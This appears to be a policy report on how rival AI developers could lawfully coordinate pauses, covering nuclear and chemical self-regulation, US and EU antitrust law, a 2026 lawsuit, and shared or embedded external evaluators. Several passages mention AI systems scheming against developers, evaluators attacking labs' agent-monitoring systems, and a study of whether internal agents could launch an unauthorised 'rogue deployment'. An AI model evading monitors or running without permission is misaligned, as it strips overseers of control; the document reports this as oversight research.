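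### How nuclear operators disciplined one another

Other industries have run private safety schemes for decades. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

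INPO relies on peer review. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant and then grades it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the utilities' chief executives at a closed meeting, so a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of colleagues. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a utility that left INPO would put its insurance at risk.

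INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management, which helped to force out the company's two top executives soon afterwards. Rees argues that the industry's self-policing depended on the NRC's backing.

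American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to these improvements. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group, and stricter regulation and commercial pressure also played a part.

Musk has suggested something similar for AI, with rival labs reviewing one another's models before release. In the 2023 expert survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, having labs scrutinize one another was among the least popular proposals, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. People at AI companies rated it higher (1.2) than academics did (0.3), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

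AI developers would find it harder than the utilities did to discipline one another. In the 1980s, most of the utilities had local monopolies and could recover much of their spending from customers, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a competitor. If A pauses, its customers can move to C the same day. An accident at A might lead to strict regulation of every developer, but it might also send A's customers to B.

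### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required every member to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In the programme's early years, however, members assessed their own compliance and the association didn't publish results for individual companies. There was no public record of the association expelling a member for breaking the codes.

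In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members, using the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 and adjusting for each factory's size and type of business. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Pollution fell across the industry, but King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care had sped this up.

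Members might have improved even more slowly without the programme, since companies chose whether to join the association. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001. They found that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

The same two economists also found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. This is plausibly because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may follow a code that has no sanctions when it helps them avoid losses. A developer that pauses gives up revenue mainly for the benefit of others, so a pause is more like the pollution rules.

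Sanctions can also affect who joins an agreement. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that the forest products industry's programme, which had expelled members for breaking its rules, attracted cleaner companies. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, didn't threaten expulsion and attracted dirtier ones. An agreement to pause AI development without penalties might likewise appeal most to developers that want a good reputation but don't expect to stop.

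The planned AI standards body could copy INPO's link to insurance. If insurers and large customers refused to deal with a developer that the body had suspended, expulsion would damage its business even though it ended the duty to pause. C would then have a commercial reason to join.

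## Antitrust law and agreements to pause

If a body run by competitors suspended a developer, and the developer lost its insurance and customers as a result, it could sue those competitors for an illegal boycott. The pause itself raises a bigger legal problem, because competing developers would be promising each other not to develop or sell something their customers want. American antitrust law has restricted such promises since the Sherman Act of 1890.

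### What section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Act bans agreements that restrain trade, whether businesses make them openly in a contract or in secret. A plaintiff must first show that separate companies made an agreement. If company A stops training a model, and company B reads about it and independently decides to stop too, neither has broken section 1, even though customers wait as long as they would under a contract. But the agreement doesn't have to be written down or legally enforceable. In 1984 the Supreme Court asked whether companies had "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and courts can infer that commitment from what the companies said and did.

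The plaintiff must also show that the agreement is unreasonable, which courts decide in two main ways. Under the per se rule, agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are illegal whatever reasons the companies give. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by considering whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. The choice of rule often determines who wins. The legal scholar Michael Carrier found in 2009 that 97% of the rule-of-reason cases decided over the previous decade failed at the first stage, because the plaintiff hadn't shown harm to competition.

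The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue over an agreement to pause. A private plaintiff who wins receives treble damages, three times the actual loss, and can collect the whole sum from any one participant. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a three-month pause makes their subscriptions worth 10% less than they would have been without it. Subscribers lose $120 million over the three months, so the damages are $360 million. A large developer could afford that, but business customers, who spend far more, could also sue.

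The risk of being sued also makes a pause harder to sustain. Damages depend on customers losing something, so developers face this cost mainly when a pause holds. In the earlier game, if A and B each expect a legal cost of 1, the value of pausing together falls from 3 to 2 for each. The expected fine needed to stop either from continuing alone rises from 2 to 3. In the repeated game without a fine, the longest tolerable delay in detecting a breach falls from six months to two. If the expected legal cost is more than 2, both would rather continue together than pause together.

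### Why safety may not be a defence

Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as an output restriction and condemn it without considering the reasons for it. Courts make exceptions, for example when they have little experience with a type of arrangement or when the product couldn't exist unless competitors cooperated. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams have to agree on rules before they can play one another, though it still found the limits illegal. A pause triggered by a failed evaluation would be unfamiliar to judges, but it would be hard to argue that frontier models can't exist without such a pause, since developers already build them.

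Even under the rule of reason, A and B might not be allowed to defend their agreement on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a rule against competitive bidding, which it defended by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers couldn't defend their rule by arguing that their profession was an exception.

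The best reply is that an AI catastrophe differs in kind from the harms judges usually consider. A client can check engineers' records and pay more for a better engineer, so competition gives engineers some reason to be careful. Most victims of an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid would not be the developer's customers, so competition for customers doesn't protect them, and no later payment could undo the harm. Felstead thinks a court might be more willing to accept a monitored pause that starts only after a failed evaluation.

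However, the Supreme Court anticipated part of this reply. Badly designed bridges also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court noted that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can seriously harm the public too. It said that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. A and B would have to persuade a judge that the harm would be large and permanent enough to put frontier AI in a separate category, and that the category wouldn't keep growing.

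They would have some support from a 1993 case about an agreement in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities coordinated financial aid so as not to compete for students. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to weigh the claim that the agreement helped poorer students to attend. That claim concerned the universities' own customers, though. A and B could similarly argue that a pause gives customers a more reliable product, but this covers only harms to customers, not the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon.

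The argument from catastrophe is more likely to persuade Congress than a court. In court, it may be most useful for persuading a judge to apply the rule of reason at all.

### How the four designs compare

Felstead's analysis of the four designs gives roughly this ranking, from the highest legal exposure to the lowest:

| Design | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing agreement | High | Competitors promise one another to limit output |
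| Shared auditor | Intermediate | Developers sign only with the auditor, but one developer's failed evaluation still stops the others |
| Voluntary pausing | Low | There is no agreement if each developer decides for itself |
| Legal mandate | None for the required pause | Obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

According to Felstead, a shared auditor has a better case for being judged under the rule of reason if it is independent and uses objective tests that leave it no discretion. But a court could still find a conspiracy among developers who each sign a separate contract with the auditor. In a 1939 Supreme Court case, a cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded restrictions on other cinemas. The Court inferred an agreement among the distributors because each knew that the others had received the demand and that the plan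 would work only if they all took part. Developers who sign identical contracts with one auditor, each on the understanding that the others will sign too, are in a similar position.

The same reasoning weakens Alaga and Schuett's hope that sending notices through the Frontier Model Forum would avoid the antitrust problem. The engineers' ban on bidding was a rule of their professional association, and the Supreme Court still struck it down.

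A developer can pause safely under antitrust law only if it does so without an agreement with its rivals. In its charter, OpenAI says that if another careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent might create an agreement.

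Public statements can also lead to charges under a different law. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, with using a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. The FTC can challenge such an invitation even if nobody accepts it. Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so is similarly conditional, although Anthropic could reply that it was addressing governments and the public.

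Felstead notes that the notices, checks and penalties that make a pause credible would also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. Price-fixing cartels use much the same tools to stop members from secretly undercutting one another, so a judge may recognize them from cartel cases. If A and B remove these measures, they are back to voluntary pausing, which has low credibility.

Joint safety work that doesn't limit output carries much less antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results, but neither promised to delay anything. Felstead thinks most cooperation of this kind would probably survive a challenge, though companies may still avoid it because they fear the cost of litigation.

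### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide.

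The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making subscriptions less valuable. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay and the other leaders' replies. Eastman's *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) reports that they also allege the coordination began to take shape months earlier. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

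The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in it. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

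The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if for-profit companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. This concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would limit competition.

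The case has at least two weak points. One is the evidence of an agreement. The September statements were too vague to be an enforceable contract. Section 1 requires less than that, but it does require a common commitment. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and conduct that independent decisions would explain equally well isn't enough. Several executives may have endorsed a slower pace because each thought it wise. OpenAI's disclosure that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks helps the plaintiffs more because it shows direct contact. But OpenAI described that work as safety cooperation, and the disclosure didn't mention SpaceXAI.

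The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They sued six days after the essay appeared, when it would have been hard to name a model it had delayed. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, and the plaintiffs may cite that, but the company presented the delay as its own decision. The plaintiffs would then need to estimate how much better their subscriptions would have been without the alleged agreement.

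Press coverage showed no sign of a ruling by early December 2026. If a judge lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages, including any about those weeks of cooperation. That prospect could discourage developers from discussing a pause even if the plaintiffs lose.

### Smog devices, diesel engines and European law

Authorities have twice acted against competitors for agreeing to hold back technology that would have protected the public. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to suppress competition in smog-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to fight smog. They shared patents royalty-free and, according to the department, agreed that no company would install a device before a date acceptable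 to all. They allegedly delayed installing one engine device on cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting the allegations. They agreed to license the relevant patents without royalties and not to conspire to delay such equipment. No court decided whether they had broken the law, so the case shows what the Justice Department was willing to challenge but sets no precedent.

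The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had developed systems that clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, the three agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The case was the first in which the Commission punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or dividing up of customers.

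The carmakers held back equipment that would have protected people, whereas A and B would hold back a model that endangers people. That is a strong moral difference, but a pause would still restrict technical development. The cases also suggest that any common standard in a safety agreement should be a minimum that each developer is free to exceed. If A and B also promised that neither would offer stronger safeguards than the other, they would be acting much like the diesel carmakers.

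The Commission acted under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and its text includes limits on technical development. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A prohibited agreement is also void, so B couldn't collect the penalty A agreed to pay for breaking the pause.

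Unlike section 1, Article 101 includes an explicit exemption. The companies have to prove that:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction is indispensable
- the agreement doesn't allow them to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

An older decision gives A and B some hope. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement in which companies that made over 90% of the washing machines sold in Europe promised to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient ones. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as customers' savings on electricity. But the companies still competed to sell better washing machines. The last condition would be much harder to meet if a pause stopped every leading developer's next model.

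### The requests for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate discussions among the companies, "or at least enable" them, by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might cover A's warning to B, but it isn't clear that it would cover their decision to stop.

The companies seem to have gone further in their later approaches to the government. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that established companies want the government's help to keep competitors out.

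Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already made a similar criticism on 15 September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and the exemption would let established companies cooperate while protected from new competitors. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Trump had also rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

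The suspicion is reasonable for the broad request. A joint pause protects the leaders' positions while it lasts, and they would have a strong say in the rules that Developer C later had to follow. But permission to warn a competitor about a failed evaluation doesn't keep anyone out of the market. The administration could refuse an exemption for a slowdown and still allow the warning.

Congress was more receptive, at least for a time. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September, they could still say that Congress had enacted no exemption.

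Antitrust specialists are mostly sceptical too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects answers from a panel of unnamed experts. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted the antitrust agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as a justification, they would soon have to consider other social goals. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't report how many experts replied, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a survey.

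### Ways to make a pause lawful

Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be the quickest remedy. From 2000 until December 2024, the two agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, or for research that at least three independent rivals could match. The leading AI developers are probably too few and too large to qualify under similar rules. In 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work. Felstead suggests that the guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But guidelines don't bind courts, and they wouldn't have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.

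A and B could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. An unclear answer could leave the companies worse off. A long review could also come too late to deal with a dangerous model, but the department can move quickly when it wants to. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to answer requests related to public health within seven days.

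The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of shared testing and research, but less clear for a promise to stop development.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government in advance. A and B could probably use it to develop evaluations together. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a member's products, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review. The Act also protects organisations that set standards, but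 not the companies that take part in them, so it is of limited use to members of the planned AI standards body.

A new exemption could protect the exchange of warnings. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, based on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Act would allow companies to exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models, which would make it much safer for A to notify B. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. It is doubtful whether a promise to stop training counts as "assistance", so an exemption meant to cover pauses should say so explicitly. It should also override state antitrust laws, or A and B could face the same claim in a state court.

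Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the government approve an agreement between competitors. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is permanent. If the President finds a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes, the government can invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must find that no agreement with less effect on competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims and, in an emergency, against customers who sue for breach of contract. An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

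The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act in August 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to people who needed them, whereas a pause would restrict supply. But the Act counts the protection of critical infrastructure as part of national defence, so an agreement to pause work on a model that can break into well-defended networks might qualify. Section 708 therefore looks like the best existing route for such an agreement. But it depends on the President, and an administration that accuses the companies of trying to shut out competitors is unlikely to invite them to draft one. C could also decline to join.

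A legal mandate removes this risk more completely, because developers A and B commit no antitrust offence by obeying a statute that requires them to stop. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but, as of June 2026, the least likely in the near term.

Encouragement from officials doesn't give competitors immunity from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices. The companies pointed out that officials had known about the scheme, but the Court held that even tacit approval gave them no immunity without authorisation from Congress. The White House accord of September 2026 therefore wouldn't protect signatories that agreed among themselves to pause. Anthropic faced no such risk when export controls took its models offline earlier that year, because it was obeying the government and had made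 no agreement with a competitor.

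## One auditor for several developers

In Alaga and Schuett's third design, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor instead of an agreement with its competitors. This reduces the developers' antitrust exposure without removing it. Each developer lets the auditor test every frontier model it builds. The auditor writes the tests with advice from the developers and keeps them up to date. Each developer promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, whether the failed model is its own or another developer's. It also allows the auditor to tell the other developers when its own models fail, and it resumes work only with the auditor's permission.

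In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that could serve as a shared auditor: ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR that December. METR has since examined models at most of the leading American developers, but none of these developers is known to have promised to pause when METR tells it to.

### A failed test at Developer A

Suppose the auditor's team at developer A runs the cyberattack evaluation before A releases its model, and the model takes over the simulated network. A second team that hasn't seen the result repeats the test over the next two days and gets the same result. The auditor then sends stop notices to A and developer B at the same time, so neither gains by waiting for the other to stop first.

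The notice B receives describes the dangerous ability and explains which models count as similar. It doesn't have to name A or reveal how A trained its model. If only two developers participate, B will know whose model failed, but with seven it might have to guess.

The auditor also has access to B's half-trained model, so it can compare the two models without showing either company the other's secrets. It can test B's latest checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the checkpoint shows no sign of the ability, the auditor might let B continue and test a new checkpoint every two weeks. Under a pausing agreement, B would have to argue before an arbitrator that its model was different while knowing little about A's model.

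The auditor decides separately when each developer may resume, so B could restart before A if its model reaches the safety threshold first. C has no contract with the auditor and keeps working. The auditor could warn C if A had agreed to that in advance. A warning would help C guard its own model, but C might also learn from it that two of its competitors had stopped.

These contracts are hard to enforce. If A secretly keeps training, it breaks a promise to the auditor, not to B. The auditor loses very little, so ordinary damages would be small. The contract could fix a large sum in advance, though the same doubts apply about whether a court would enforce that. The contract could also let B claim damages, but that would bring back a commitment between competitors. The auditor's most practical sanction is to announce that A hasn't stopped, after which B would probably resume too.

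### What developers gain by sharing an auditor

If A and B use the same auditor, a pass means the same for both. A developer will be more willing to stop if it knows that its rival faces equally hard tests. Alaga and Schuett also expect an outside auditor to be less biased than a developer testing its own model, and so more likely to impose a pause when one is necessary.

An auditor working inside the companies can also find problems earlier. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, also says that some of the worst dangers may come from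 models that a company uses internally long before release. The risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider who sees only the finished model can't check those.

Continuous access would also make cheating easier to detect. In the repeated game between A and B, the pause held only if a breach was discovered within six months. An auditor that could read both companies' computing records every day might discover a breach within days, although a developer determined to cheat would try to keep the prohibited work out of those records.

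One auditor can also apply what it learns at one company to another. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR's *Updates* page reports that in October one of its employees and a colleague from another research group did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who knows about a vulnerability at one company can look for it at the next, without the two companies having to describe their defences to each other.

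### Power, mistakes and secrets

Developers may not want to give one organisation so much power. Alaga and Schuett think developers might accept this if they trusted the auditor, the tests were objective enough and their main competitors joined too, but that even these conditions might not be enough. The auditor would need some discretion, especially in deciding when a model was safe, and each decision could be very expensive for someone. If A earns $40 billion a year and a three-month pause costs it 5% of its revenue for that period, it loses $500 million. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, far less than it would need to compensate A for a mistaken pause.

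The contract would have to protect the auditor from being sued for honest mistakes. Otherwise the auditor might hesitate to call a pause, because a developer can prove its losses from a needless pause more easily than the public can prove harm from a missed one.

A shared auditor is also likely to repeat its mistakes across developers. Suppose that A's and B's models are both dangerous and that any one auditor misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If A and B use different auditors whose mistakes are unrelated, both models pass 1% of the time. If they share an auditor, a flaw in the test that hides the danger in A's model will probably hide it in B's too, so both could pass close to 10% of the time. Similarly, a flaw that makes the test fail safe models would stop both developers unnecessarily.

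The auditor would hold secrets from every participant, including methods for getting their models to do dangerous things. Alaga and Schuett warn that auditors probably can't defend themselves as well as the leading labs can, so sharing secrets with an auditor would increase the risk of theft. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

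Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material on their own premises, although auditors would still remember what they learned there. Alaga and Schuett suggest letting auditors inspect a model's weights in secure rooms with no network connection.

Strict confidentiality also gets in the way of a coordinated pause. In a February post, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know what it can do or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules make leaks less likely, but they mean that the auditor's team at company B might not know what its team at company A had found. A shared auditor would need a few people allowed to see both companies' results, and those people would be obvious targets for spies and recruiters.

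Auditors are also short of staff. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations are "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development, and struggle to build tests fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR sent six people to Anthropic. At that rate, an auditor covering six developers would need 36 people, and more if a second team had to confirm every failure.

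### Several auditors and the search for a lenient one

Alaga and Schuett also consider a version in which each developer hires its own auditor. Some auditors might be specialists such as METR or Apollo, and others might be large accounting firms that subcontract the testing because they lack the expertise. If a model failed any auditor's evaluation, every developer would still have to pause. That auditor would notify either the other developers directly or their auditors, who would each tell their own client.

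Letting each developer choose its own auditor is easier to set up than sharing one, because the developers don't have to agree on an auditor. Different auditors may also find different dangers. But someone still has to decide whether failing one auditor's test is as serious as failing another's, and a developer can look for an auditor that is unlikely to fail it.

The risk of missing a dangerous model depends heavily on the rules for reporting results. Suppose five auditors each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer can try all five in private and publish a single pass, a dangerous model gets through 41% of the time. If any one failure starts a pause, a dangerous model almost never gets through, but every extra auditor adds to the risk of a false alarm. A sensible compromise would be to require auditors to register every evaluation before it begins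 and report every result, and to have a second auditor confirm a failure before the pause spreads to other developers.

Registration wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. American banks have had a similar choice. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, changed its type of banking licence, which moved it to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office was funded by fees from the companies it supervised and had a reputation for being easier on them. Countrywide had to be rescued by a sale within a year, mostly because of loans it had made before the switch, so the new supervisor wasn't much to blame. But Congress thought badly enough of the office to abolish it in 2010. An AI auditor that depended on its clients' fees would have the same reason to be lenient, and it would lack a government's legal powers.

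### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing yet to a shared auditor was a pilot METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

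So one outside body can assess four competitors at once and publish its conclusions without their approval. But a pause would need much stricter terms than these. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it had approved the use of its private information. In a pause, that would let A leave on the day its model failed, and B would never find out why. Each company could also have its private information removed or made anonymous, and METR disclosed these changes only where it thought the missing details mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

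METR acknowledged that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its reporting. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor important to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A shared auditor couldn't be so tactful, because its main job would be to announce when one company's model had failed.

In October 2026, METR gained more lasting access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)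 also reported that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR reviewed the same Anthropic risk report under both the old terms and the new ones. METR had agreed to the first review, published on 20 October, before the new arrangement, and Anthropic could veto publication and remove anything it liked. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic removed nothing and the evaluators kept all their conclusions, but they had seen only the risk report. For the second review, published on 5 November, METR also had extensive private data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

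In that second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Under the 2023 scheme, a disagreement like this could decide whether several companies stopped work. Here it was only an opinion, published almost four months after 15 July. METR may have told Anthropic earlier, but a competitor relying on the published review could have kept training during those months.

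OpenAI began with shorter and narrower assignments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and conversations with employees. Employees may be less frank in those conversations because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that was partly about contact with METR.

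Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. Apollo will look for this during training, in tests and in OpenAI's everyday use of the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

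| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February–March 2026 | Best internal models and private information about their use | No veto, but companies could redact details or leave silently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with limits on access | Public reports, including the limits on the work |
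| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Staff on site for six weeks to review alignment tests | Findings go to OpenAI and the public |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that the company invited them voluntarily. Both points seem fair. A team that stays for six weeks can learn a lot about a company's tests, but it can't watch for breaches of a pause after it leaves.

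No public evidence shows that any of these contracts lets an evaluator warn a competitor or order a pause. The evaluators' announced job is to investigate and report. Amodei wrote that they should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. METR has people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it might well learn of a dangerous result at one company while studying a similar model at the other, but it would have no known right to tell the second company to stop.

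Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors work for public authorities that can order a bank to end an unsafe practice. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. That conclusion is right about METR's power to stop a training run, but it goes too far if a check includes embarrassing publicity, which METR can now create without permission.

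### The White House Accord and the proposed standards body

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX all promised external audits under the White House Accord of September 2026. The accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

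| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
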